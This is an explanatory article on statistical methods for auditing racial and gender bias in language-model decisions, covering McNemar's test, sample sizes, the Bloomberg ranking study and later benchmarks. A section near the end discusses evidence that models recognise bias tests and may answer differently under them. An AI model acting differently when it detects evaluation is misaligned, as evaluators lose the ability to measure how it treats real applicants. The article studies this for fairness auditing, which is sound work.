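McNemar's test is a way to check whether a callback gap could be due to chance. It uses only the discordant pairs, those in which the two versions got different answers, and compares how many favour each version. If the name has no effect on the chance of a yes, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either version.

In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 discordant pairs. A fair coin tossed 1,396 times gives 698 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 19. The White name won 953 times, which is 255 more than expected and nearly 14 standard deviations away. McNemar's formula puts the same comparison into one number, where b and c are the two counts:

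χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

The −1 is a small correction for the counts being whole numbers. If the name had no effect, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 186 rules out chance for practical purposes.

The table shows the results for all 14 models. A negative gap favours Black names.

| Model | Overall yes rate | Only White name got yes | Only Black name got yes | Gap in points (95% interval) |
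|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) |
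| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |

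GPT-3.5-turbo has the highest yes rate in the table, at 91%, which makes its gap look smaller than it may feel to an applicant. It refused about 8% of applicants with White names and 10% of those with Black names, so a Black name raised the chance of refusal by roughly a quarter.

Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test for sex on 13 of the models, with 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve models significantly favoured women, by 0.18 points to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), and two had no clear gap. The researchers think later training to make models behave well may have pushed them towards both Black and female names. That would fit the pattern, but the test recorded only the models' answers, so it can't show what caused them.

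They also describe temperature zero as making each decision deterministic, but they used commercial servers, where other researchers have found some variation between runs. This variation does not undermine the callback gaps. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that rerun noise creates discordant pairs equally in both directions, so McNemar's test remains valid with one run of each version.

Sampling noise does affect what one can say about individual pairs. Gemma-4-31B had the fewest discordant pairs, 547, or 2.3% of the total, which is the same rate at which the model on a commercial server disagreed with itself in the clinical experiment. The tasks and models differ, so we can't conclude anything about Gemma from the match. Noise alone could conceivably produce that many discordant pairs, but it could not plausibly split them 193 to 354. GPT-5.4-mini's discordant pairs split almost evenly,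 871 to 904. They could come from names that push the model in both directions, or from a model that would have contradicted itself anyway. Separating the two requires rerunning the unchanged files.

### How many pairs a test needs

Before running a test, it is worth calculating how large a gap it could find. The calculation needs the share of pairs that will be discordant, d, and the gap the tester wants to detect, g, both as fractions. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of pairs is approximately

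n ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. GPT-3.5-turbo had 5.8% discordant pairs, so detecting a one-percentage-point gap would take 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.01², or about 4,550 pairs. Around 264 of them would be discordant, split roughly 155 to 109.

The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. A half-point gap needs about 18,200 pairs, while a three-point gap needs only about 500. Testing a noisier model takes more pairs. GPT-oss-120b gave discordant answers in 11.7% of pairs, which would double the requirement for a one-point gap to about 9,200.

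The formula can also be solved for the detection floor, the smallest effect that a given test could reliably have found. At GPT-3.5-turbo's rate, the floor is about 0.44 points for 24,024 pairs. For 200 pairs, it is nearly five points, which is larger than any racial gap in the table.

Small pilots are useful for estimating d, but their estimates can be far from the true value. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated how many cases would yield 25 discordant pairs if the patient's description had no effect. They got 184 using the rate from their first four patients and 289 using the rate from sixteen patients.

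### Shared postings, shared names and many tests

These formulas treat every pair as independent. But Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, and the model may react to a posting similarly each time. If the four pairs always agreed, the test would effectively have about 6,000 observations, and its margin of error would be twice as wide.

They dealt with this by treating the four pairs from each posting as a cluster. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, and calculated the gap across all the pairs belonging to those postings. They did this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps. For GPT-3.5-turbo, that range was 1.82 to 2.43 points, almost identical to the range calculated by treating every pair as independent, so sharing a posting evidently made little difference.

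Names also repeat, far more often than postings do. If the lists contained 40 names for each race, every name would appear in about 600 pairs, so a model with an odd reaction to two or three names would repeat it hundreds of times. The intervals don't account for this because they cluster only by posting, which shows how the gap might change with other postings but the same names. Resampling the names too, or reporting the gap for each name separately, would show whether the result depends on a few of them. The large gaps in the table would probably remain, but a gap of 0.4 points might not.

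Testing many models makes a false alarm more likely. Each test has a 5% chance of one when there is no gap, so 14 independent tests have a 51% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 14 models, a result's p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance alone) must then be below 0.0036. Gemini-2.5-flash, at 0.041, and Grok-4.1-fast, at 0.019, are no longer significant. Seven of the later models still show a significant preference for Black names, and GPT-3.5-turbo still shows one for White names.

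The correction for multiple comparisons only works if the tester counts every test, including the unreported ones. Someone who compares five groups on ten decisions has run dozens of tests, even if they report only the two most striking differences.

### "Not significant" and "shown to be small"

A nonsignificant result may mean that the model treats the groups alike, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. The clinical pilot with four patients could not have reached significance on any one outcome, even if all four decisions had changed in the same direction, because the smallest p-value that four discordant pairs can produce is 0.125.

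An equivalence test asks the more useful question of whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, say one percentage point in either direction. The model passes if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. (The figure is 90% because the test checks the two ends separately, at 5% each.)

By this standard, the four models in the table with no significant gap all pass with a margin of one point, since even their wider 95% intervals stay within 0.73 points of zero. This shows that their average gaps are small, at least for these postings, names and prompt. Gemma-4-31B also passes, although its gap is significant. The gap almost certainly favours Black names but is almost certainly smaller than one point.

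Gao and colleagues set no such margin, and choosing one after seeing the results makes it easy to pick a number that every model meets. Statistics can't determine what the margin should be, because that depends on the gap's practical effect. If 50,000 people with Black names apply to a large employer, a one-percentage-point gap means 500 fewer of them get a phone call.

### The Bloomberg study and its critics

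In 2024, Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti of Bloomberg reported that GPT-3.5 ranked job applicants differently depending on the race and sex their names suggested. The models they tested are now old, but the dispute that followed involved nearly every problem described above.

The reporters chose job descriptions from Fortune 500 companies for four roles: financial analyst, software engineer, HR specialist and retail manager. For each role they had GPT-4 write eight résumés, which they edited to have the same education, years of experience and last job title. They compiled 800 names, 100 for each of eight groups (Black, White, Hispanic and Asian men and women). The names came from voter and census data and belonged to the intended group at least 90% of the time, according to the extract of *OpenAI’s GPT Is a Recruiter’s Dream Tool. Tests Show There’s Racial Bias* on the research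 blog beSpacific. The reporters gave each of the eight résumés a name from a different group, shuffled the order, since a model may favour a position in a list, and asked for a ranking. They repeated this about 1,000 times per role.

ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace* reported that GPT-3.5 put an Asian name first in 32% of rankings for the analyst job. If that figure combines men and women, chance would give 25%. *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, published by the Online Journalism Awards, which gave the project a prize, reported that names typical of Asian women came first more than twice as often as those typical of Black men. For the HR job, names typical of Hispanic women came first nearly twice as often as those of any group of men. No group did worst in every role. OpenAI replied that results from its unmodified models may not reflect how customers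 use them, and that businesses could remove names before submitting résumés.

Bloomberg wrote that GPT-3.5's preferences would fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule. Regulators are meant to apply it to one position at a time, as Fortune (2026) explained in a report on the hiring-software company Pymetrics.

With eight groups and 1,000 rankings, a sorter that picks at random would usually fail this benchmark. Each group should come first 125 times on average, but the counts will scatter. For eight groups, the gap between the luckiest and the unluckiest is typically about 2.85 times √125, or 32. The luckiest group then comes first about 141 times and the unluckiest about 109 times, and

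109 / 141 ≈ 0.77

which is below 0.80. With 10,000 rankings, the same sorter would typically score about 0.92 and pass. Failing the four-fifths rule in an experiment of this size is therefore no evidence of bias by itself. A ratio below one half, like the one between Black men and Asian women for the analyst job, is a different matter. Random picking would almost never produce it.

Aline Lerner of interviewing.io made a broader objection. Her company offers practice interviews and connects engineers with employers, so it has a business interest in whether recruiters trust AI to read résumés. Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, pointed out that Bloomberg had reported no significance tests, and ran them on the counts that Bloomberg had published on GitHub. She used a chi-squared test, which takes the difference between each group's count and 125, squares it, divides by 125 and adds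 up the eight results. These are her p-values:

| Role | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |

On these figures, GPT-3.5 treated the groups differently in two of the four roles, and GPT-4 showed no significant difference in any. These results hardly support Lerner's opening statement that the data contained no evidence of racial bias. Her table confirms Bloomberg's main examples, the analyst and HR jobs.

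The conclusion that GPT-4 showed no bias is also too strong. Suppose one group came first in 8.5% of rankings instead of 12.5%, losing about a third of its top places to the other seven. A chi-squared test on 1,000 rankings would detect this about 80% of the time, but it would often miss a loss of a fifth. Lerner concedes in a footnote that 10,000 rankings might have revealed a bias that 1,000 did not.

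Lerner's result for software engineers is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's article. Bloomberg reported that GPT ranked Black women first for this job 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best-performing group. Lerner is right that 11% is unremarkable, since the group that a random sorter ranked first least often would have a similar rate. But if 11% is 36% below the best group's rate, that group came first about 17% of the time (11 / 0.64). That is about 172 of 1,000 rankings, and random picking would very rarely put any group first that often.

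These two figures set a lower limit on chi-squared. The best group contributes 47² / 125, or about 17.6, and Black women contribute 15² / 125, or 1.8. The other six groups share the remaining 718 first places and add at least 1.4, the amount they would add if they shared them equally. The total is at least 20.7, so the p-value is at most about 0.004. Even if Bloomberg rounded its percentages in the way most favourable to Lerner, the p-value would be only about 0.035, compared with her 0.47.

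The two sides may have used different counts. Bloomberg's percentages would be compatible with Lerner's p-value if they came from about 320 rankings, but both sides describe roughly 1,000. The conflict also remains if the 11% refers to GPT-4, for which Lerner gives a p-value of 0.17 in her table and 0.24 in her text. Resolving it would require redoing the calculation from the counts for that one job, because the published percentages and p-values are not enough.

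Even a correct p-value would cover only part of the uncertainty. With 100 names per group and 1,000 rankings, Bloomberg accounted well for the choice of names and the randomness of the output. But it used only one job description and eight similar résumés for each role. The preference for women's names in the HR job may be a reaction to HR work in general or to something in that advertisement, and another 1,000 rankings of the same résumés would not show which.

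## How the form of the question changes the result

Bloomberg's reporters asked a model to rank eight résumés, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on one profile at a time. A model could treat the same applicants alike when answering one of these questions but not the other, so studies may get different results even if their models have the same preferences.

A bank could ask a model to score the Walsh and Washington files from 1 to 5, to answer yes or no for each, or to rank them with others in a single prompt. A charity with a fixed budget could ask the model to divide the money. A difference that appears in one format may not appear in another. A model that scores Walsh slightly higher may still approve both women. In a ranking, a slight preference can decide who comes first, but so can the order in which the prompt lists the candidates. Dividing money shows how large a preference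 is, and the model can always give equal shares.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, all now old, three separate questions about 120 résumés. Taken together, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men, and most also rated women as more qualified. But when asked what salary to offer, every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The pay gap was small, under three cents on the dollar across all industries. An employer who tested only the hiring question would have concluded that these models favoured women.

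### Ranking by text similarity

Some screening software uses an embedding model instead of asking a model a question. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The software ranks résumés by how closely their lists match the list for the job description. The usual measure scales each list so that its squares add up to 1, multiplies the two lists number by number, and adds up the results. If the job description's list is (0.8, 0.6), a résumé with the list (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and one with (0, 1) scores 0.60. Adding a name to a résumé shifts its numbers slightly, which can move it up or down the ranking.

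In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three such models with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They compared how often White and Black names appeared in the top 10% of résumés for each job. White names appeared there significantly more often in 85.1% of the tests, and Black names in 8.6%.

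In those tests, the White men's and women's names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used names that were equally common, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Name familiarity apparently affected the models' choices at least partly. That would still harm applicants with rare names, but it makes the 85% figure poor evidence about race itself. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan's 2025 summary for the Brookings Institution, repeats the 85% figure without mentioning the reversal.

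### FairFund-Bench: the same requests in three formats

To isolate the effect of the format, a tester has to keep the cases the same and change the question. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) did this with requests for charitable aid. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals by hand, modelled on real GoFundMe campaigns for help with medical bills, rent or education. He combined each appeal with four races and two genders to make 600 requests. Names were the only signal of race and gender, and he chose names that people had rated as about equally competent and hardworking.

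Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated single requests from 1 to 5. They also received bundles, which are prompts containing several requests, and either ranked the requests or divided $10,000 among them.

The bundles for race came in two versions. In a transparent bundle, four people tell exactly the same story and only the names differ, so the comparison is plain to see. In a disguised bundle, each person tells a different story. A single disguised bundle reveals nothing about race, because the model may simply have found one story more urgent than another. But the bundles come in sets of four, arranged like this:

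| | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| Prompt 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| Prompt 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| Prompt 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

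Over the four prompts, each group tells each story once and appears once in each place in the list. A more moving story or a better place therefore helps every group equally, so any difference between the groups' averages must come from the names or from chance.

When the models rated single requests, minority claimants scored slightly higher than White claimants, by 0.09 points for Black names, 0.06 for Hispanic names and 0.05 for Asian names. When the models ranked requests, Asian claimants came an average of 0.067 positions behind White claimants, equivalent to losing one place in one of every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, a result that chance could explain, and Black claimants showed no difference. Lukk concludes that the format can change the direction of bias, but his results support a reversal only for Asian claimants, and both of those effects are small.

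The format made a more visible difference when the models divided money. In transparent bundles that varied race or gender, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally in only about a third of the race bundles. In disguised bundles, the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time for race and 28% for gender. The average racial gap rose from $36 in transparent bundles to $121 in disguised ones, and the gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

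Lukk infers that transparent tests understate the disparities that models produce when the comparison is less obvious. This may be right, but the dollar figures make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. They average the size of each model's gap, regardless of which group it favoured, so the result is above zero unless every model's gap is exactly zero. If the models had no racial preference but chance moved each measured gap with a standard error of $100, the average gap would still be about $80. Equal splits contain no such noise, so a transparent bundle will show a smaller gap than a disguised one even when race makes no difference.

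Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe nearly making a similar mistake with *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark for hiring, lending and medical decisions. In an early draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the spread of six random numbers averages about 2.25 times the difference between two, so most of the apparent disparity came from comparing six values with two.

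A placebo test would show how much of the $121 is noise. The tester would build disguised bundles in which all four people have names from the same group, label the people at random as groups A to D, and measure the gaps between these labeled groups. FairFund-Bench has seven kinds of bundle, but none is a placebo of this kind.

### What the stated cause of need did

Each appeal in FairFund-Bench came in five versions that differed in how they explained the person's trouble. In three versions of one rent appeal, the person was laid off after months of weak sales, quit in the hope of finding better work, or lost the job by missing shifts because of drinking. A fourth version added to the drinking story that the person was in treatment and 30 days sober, and a fifth gave no cause.

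The models responded strongly to the cause of a person's trouble. On average, they gave $469 more to people whose trouble came from outside than to those who had made a poor choice. People who had made a poor choice got $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause such as drinking, and people who were addressing a stigmatised problem got $795 more than those who were not. Grok 4.20 raised this last average by giving $3,508 more to people who sought treatment. Without that model, the average would be about $590. In rankings, each of these differences moved a person by more than one full position, compared with 0.067 of a position for the Asian penalty.

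Lukk describes the effects of cause as roughly ten times as large as those of race and gender. That is a fair summary of the rankings, but for money the ratio depends on which figures one compares. The dollar amounts above come from transparent bundles, where the race gap was $36. In disguised bundles, which he analysed for a subset of the appeals, the median model gave only $165 more for an outside cause than for a poor choice. That is not much more than the $121 average for race, although the race figure probably includes more noise. When the models were instructed to consider who was "most deserving of support", the $165 gap rose to $381.

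The preferences were consistent across models and formats, and they match those that surveys find among the public in Western countries. That doesn't mean a charity should want a model to apply them. A model that gives less to people with a drinking problem applies a criterion that many people share but the charity may never have chosen.

### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in areas that regulators watch. They took 36 invented files from the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, 12 each for hiring, consumer credit and emergency triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). They gave each file the same 40 names Lukk used, and sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and the open-weight models Qwen3.5-397B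 and Kimi K3.

The models rated each file from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, and ranked files in bundles of four. The rankings used four kinds of bundle:

- the same file under four names, one for each race (transparent)
- the same file under four names of one race and sex, with a different hobby or neighbourhood for each
- four files of different quality under names of different races (disguised)
- four files of different quality under names of one race and sex (a placebo).

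Unlike Lukk, the researchers told the models that they could give equal ranks.

The main test, chosen before data collection, was whether the difference between Black and White names in hiring changed direction between ratings and rankings. It did not, and the estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17). The plan also included 36 comparisons across four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female), three areas and three formats, none of which remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

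In the ratings, Black names still scored 0.047 points higher than White names in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the advantage that Lukk had found. In triage, the difference was close to zero. The hiring and lending results would each be significant on their own. The p-value for lending is about 0.003, but if only one result out of 36 stands out, its p-value must be below 0.05 / 36, or 0.0014. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the results could be read as showing a small, consistent advantage for Black names. If there is one in hiring, it is probably smaller than the 0.09 points in the aid study, though the upper bound of 0.084 is only just below that. When they let two of the models reason before answering, those models' advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

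In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the callback rate was 0.2 percentage points higher for White names, with an interval that included zero. The test could reliably have detected a gap of about half a percentage point.

### What the ranking test could have detected

Vohra and Ravikiran checked how small an effect their ranking test could detect by planting disparities of known size in the disguised triage rankings and running the usual analysis. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Their estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals around both included zero. The method therefore measures large effects well, but in a test of this size, an effect as small as the one Lukk reported would be indistinguishable from noise.

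The researchers also calculated detection floors, which are about 2.8 times the standard error. The square of 2.8, 7.85, appeared in the formula for the number of pairs for the same reason. To rule out a penalty of the published size, they used an equivalence test with a margin of 0.067 positions. The estimate plus 1.645 standard errors had to be less than this margin.

The table shows the difference, in positions, between Black and White names in disguised rankings. The researchers reported no equivalence test for lending or triage, so the last column gives the best possible case for those two, in which the estimate is exactly zero.

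| Area | Bundles per model | Standard error | Detection floor | Largest gap not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, first run | 150 | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.174 |
| Hiring, with extra bundles | 750 | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.052 |
| Lending | 150 | 0.047 | 0.132 | at least 0.077 |
| Triage | 150 | 0.083 | 0.232 | at least 0.137 |

The first hiring run could not exclude a penalty of 0.067 positions. The researchers then added 600 bundles per model, which brought the estimate to 0.008 and the largest remaining gap to 0.052. They disclosed that they had decided to add the bundles after seeing the first estimate, although they had fixed the margin before analysing the new data. They added no bundles in lending or triage, where the standard errors were so large that even an estimate of zero would not have excluded a penalty of the published size. The lending and triage results therefore neither confirm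 nor exclude such a penalty.

The equivalence test for hiring, like the study's main test, compares Black names with White ones, but Lukk found the 0.067 penalty for Asian names and none for Black names. The test therefore shows only that models don't penalise Black applicants in hiring by as much as Lukk's models penalised Asian claimants for aid. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant difference for Asian names in hiring, but their intervals for that group are much too wide to exclude an effect as small as 0.067.

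### Position in the list

In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between demographic groups. The study's title rests largely on this comparison, but the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that position mattered about as much as anything the names conveyed.

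A tester can separate a preference for a candidate from a preference for a place in the list by running each comparison in both orders. Let v be the margin by which the model favours whoever comes first, q its preference for Walsh over Washington, and b its preference for the first place:

Walsh first: v₁ = q + b

Washington first: v₂ = −q + b

If Walsh wins by 0.5 when she is listed first, and Washington wins by 0.1 when Washington is listed first, then half the sum of the two margins is 0.3, and half the difference is 0.2. The first number is b, the advantage of being listed first, and the second is q, the preference for Walsh. A tester who always listed Walsh first would report a preference of 0.5, which is 2.5 times the real one.

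*The Format is the Filter* (2026) used this method on models that judge other models' answers, with 500 candidate answers for each judge. A DeepSeek model and a Qwen model each favoured the second position by 0.33, while Nvidia's Nemotron favoured the first by 0.89. An average over several models, like the 0.11 above, may therefore hide larger effects that partly cancel out. Order can also affect ratings. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a cosmetic change of order in the scoring instructions changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts.

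The order in which candidates are listed does not bias a test in which every group appears equally often in every position, but it can still affect real applicants. If a model preferred the first candidate and an employer always listed candidates alphabetically, the model would favor surnames near the start of the alphabet, which are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

### A false race effect

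Vohra and Ravikiran also ran part of the hiring test with two other wordings of the instruction. With one of them, Black names received an average rating of 3.01 and White names 3.43, from which they estimated a race effect of −0.32. That would have been by far the largest effect in the study and would have suggested that a trivial change of wording can make a model discriminate.

The cause was a mistake in assigning the names. The full test gave every file all 40 names, but this smaller one gave each file only some of them, in a regular pattern. The pattern repeated in step with the list of files, so some files kept receiving Black names and others White names. The files with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. That difference is almost exactly the gap that seemed to come from the new wording.

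When the researchers compared names on the same files, the effect fell to −0.01. They then reassigned the names so that every file had an equal number from each group, and the effect was 0.01. The earlier comparison was not a paired test, because the two groups had different applications. They found the error by checking whether each group's files had scored equally well under neutral conditions. Testers can make the same check before interpreting a gap.

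### Do models recognise a test?

The equal splits in FairFund-Bench look like a sign that the model recognized the test. Lukk considers this explanation and two others. The model may have learned in training to respond in a certain way to prompts that resemble bias tests, without inferring their purpose. Or it may simply be doing the right thing, since people with identical needs should get the same amount.

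*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) supports the idea that models can recognize a test, and both Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran rely on it. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), Gao and Kreiss found that models' choices shift when a prompt looks more like a test. They gave six open-weight models sentences about people with physical features such as a moustache or long hair, and measured which pronoun each model was likely to use next. When the prompt included an explicit instruction or mentioned gender, as bias tests often do, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely. For most models, the shift averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different pronouns).

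Gao and Kreiss decline to conclude that the models detected that they were being tested. Text that resembles a bias test may have had different pronouns from other text in the training data, and a model that has learned this pattern will reproduce it without detecting a test. Under either explanation, results from an obvious test may not show how a model treats real applicants.

Lukk argues that equal splitting is specific to protected attributes, because the models almost never split equally in transparent bundles that varied the cause of need. But unlike a name, the cause of need is a plausible reason to give someone more money. The models may have been ignoring any detail irrelevant to the decision, whether or not it concerned a protected attribute.

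The later study tests this with its hobby bundles. For each kind of bundle, Vohra and Ravikiran also started a new session, showed the model a request it had received earlier, and asked what the request was for. They asked this either as an open question or with five options, one of which was a test of fairness or demographic bias.

| Bundle | Tied | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, multiple choice |
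|---|---|---|---|
| Same file, different races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Same file, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different files, different races | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different files, same race | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models tied candidates who differed only in a hobby just as reliably as candidates who differed only in race. This undermines the idea that models tie candidates only when they see a protected attribute. Recognizing a test may still matter, because the models also called the hobby bundles fairness tests 89% of the time. The bundles that looked like tests were exactly those with otherwise identical files, so the data can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of the matching files.

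To separate the effect of identical files from the effect of recognizing a test, a tester would need bundles in which the two don't occur together. One bundle could contain four clearly different files and a statement that this is a fairness test. Another could contain identical files and an innocent explanation, such as a system that sometimes receives duplicate applications. If models still tied the duplicates while describing the task as routine, recognition would be an unlikely cause.

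The last column of the table mainly shows why the multiple-choice results need caution. The models called 74% of the placebo bundles fairness tests, although these contained no demographic contrast. Listing that answer as an option evidently led many models to choose it. The open question avoids this problem, but the replies were scored with a simple keyword rule, and a model may not mention something that affected its answer. Both questions were also asked after the decision, in a separate session, so the replies show how a model describes a prompt when asked about it, not what influenced the original ranking.

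Multiple-choice answers can also differ from free text in measurements of bias. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) had models choose a response to a stereotype and write a rationale for their choice. The choice and the rationale expressed different positions in 34.2% of the 7,959 usable responses.

### How far the second study refutes the first

Vohra and Ravikiran refute a general version of Lukk's claim, that switching from rating to ranking usually turns an advantage for minorities into a penalty. They found no such reversal in any of the three areas or five models they tested. Their result also makes question format a less convincing explanation for the contradictions between earlier hiring studies, which differed in their models, names and résumés as well.

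They suggest that part of the original reversal may have come from forcing the models to choose an order. Lukk's instruction did not allow equal ranks, so a model that gave them produced an invalid answer. This happened in 6.8% of his transparent race bundles, whereas the models in the later study were allowed to give equal ranks and did so in all of theirs. Vohra and Ravikiran left out a forced version because they expected it to measure only position. That assumes the answer to the question, since a slight leaning towards certain names might decide a forced choice between identical files.

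Forced ranking is a weaker explanation for the results in disguised bundles, where the files differ and a model has real grounds for an order. When Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the Asian penalty from Lukk's data, it was 0.050 positions in transparent bundles and 0.075 in disguised ones. In the disguised bundles, Lukk's models almost never tried to tie candidates, and the later models never gave all four the same rank. Permission to tie may therefore have mattered less there, although models could still have given two of the four candidates the same rank.

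The difference could also come from the materials. A personal appeal for rent money may bring out associations with a name that a credit file does not. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original requests on their own five models, Asian names ranked 0.064 positions lower and Black names were rated 0.193 points higher. Both results are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with his effects or with no effect.

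The later study did not test how models divide money, so it leaves unchanged both Lukk's finding that equal splits mostly disappear in disguised bundles and the doubt about how much of the $121 is noise. Repeating Lukk's test with placebo bundles would settle that doubt. Running the disguised hiring rankings with and without permission to tie would show whether forcing a model to choose matters. To test for an effect of Asian names, the hiring experiment would need at least 750 bundles per model, the number it took to exclude a penalty for Black names.

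## Realistic inputs and the settings in which models decide

Most of the tests described so far gave a model a short file and asked it one question. A bank that uses a model to screen loans is likely to add other steps. Its software might first copy the applicant's income from scanned payslips and fetch a credit report. The prompt might include the bank's lending policy and instructions on how selective to be. A loan officer might then read the model's answer before deciding. Each step can create or remove a difference in how applicants named Walsh and Washington are treated. If the software that reads the payslips leaves out names, the model can't respond to them, even if it did in a test. A bare prompt is also easier for a model to recognise as a test, which may affect its answers.

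### A company name and a selective employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined whether models that treat applicants alike in a simple prompt still do so when the prompt resembles an employer's. Marks works at Anthropic, and the test included its Claude models. They used 111 or 120 real résumés from IT workers, depending on the run, and gave each one names and pronouns for Black and White men and women. The model acted as a screening agent and decided, yes or no, whether to interview each applicant.

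Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. One was a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, from Anthropic's 2023 evaluation, prohibited discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups. The third was to check whether a requirement that an applicant did not meet was really necessary. The fourth and longest was a warning against favouring anyone because of their race.

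For the realistic version, the researchers named Meta as the employer, listed the job locations and pasted in the description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The table gives averages over the four instructions, calculated from the paper's raw data. A positive gap favours Black applicants.

| Model | Gap in points, simple prompt | Gap in points, Meta's text | Yes rate, simple prompt | Yes rate, Meta's text |
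|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

With single instructions, the gap reached 15 points. Most models also favoured women once the prompt included Meta's text, usually by a smaller margin. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points with the simple prompt, so that prompt did not always produce unbiased results.

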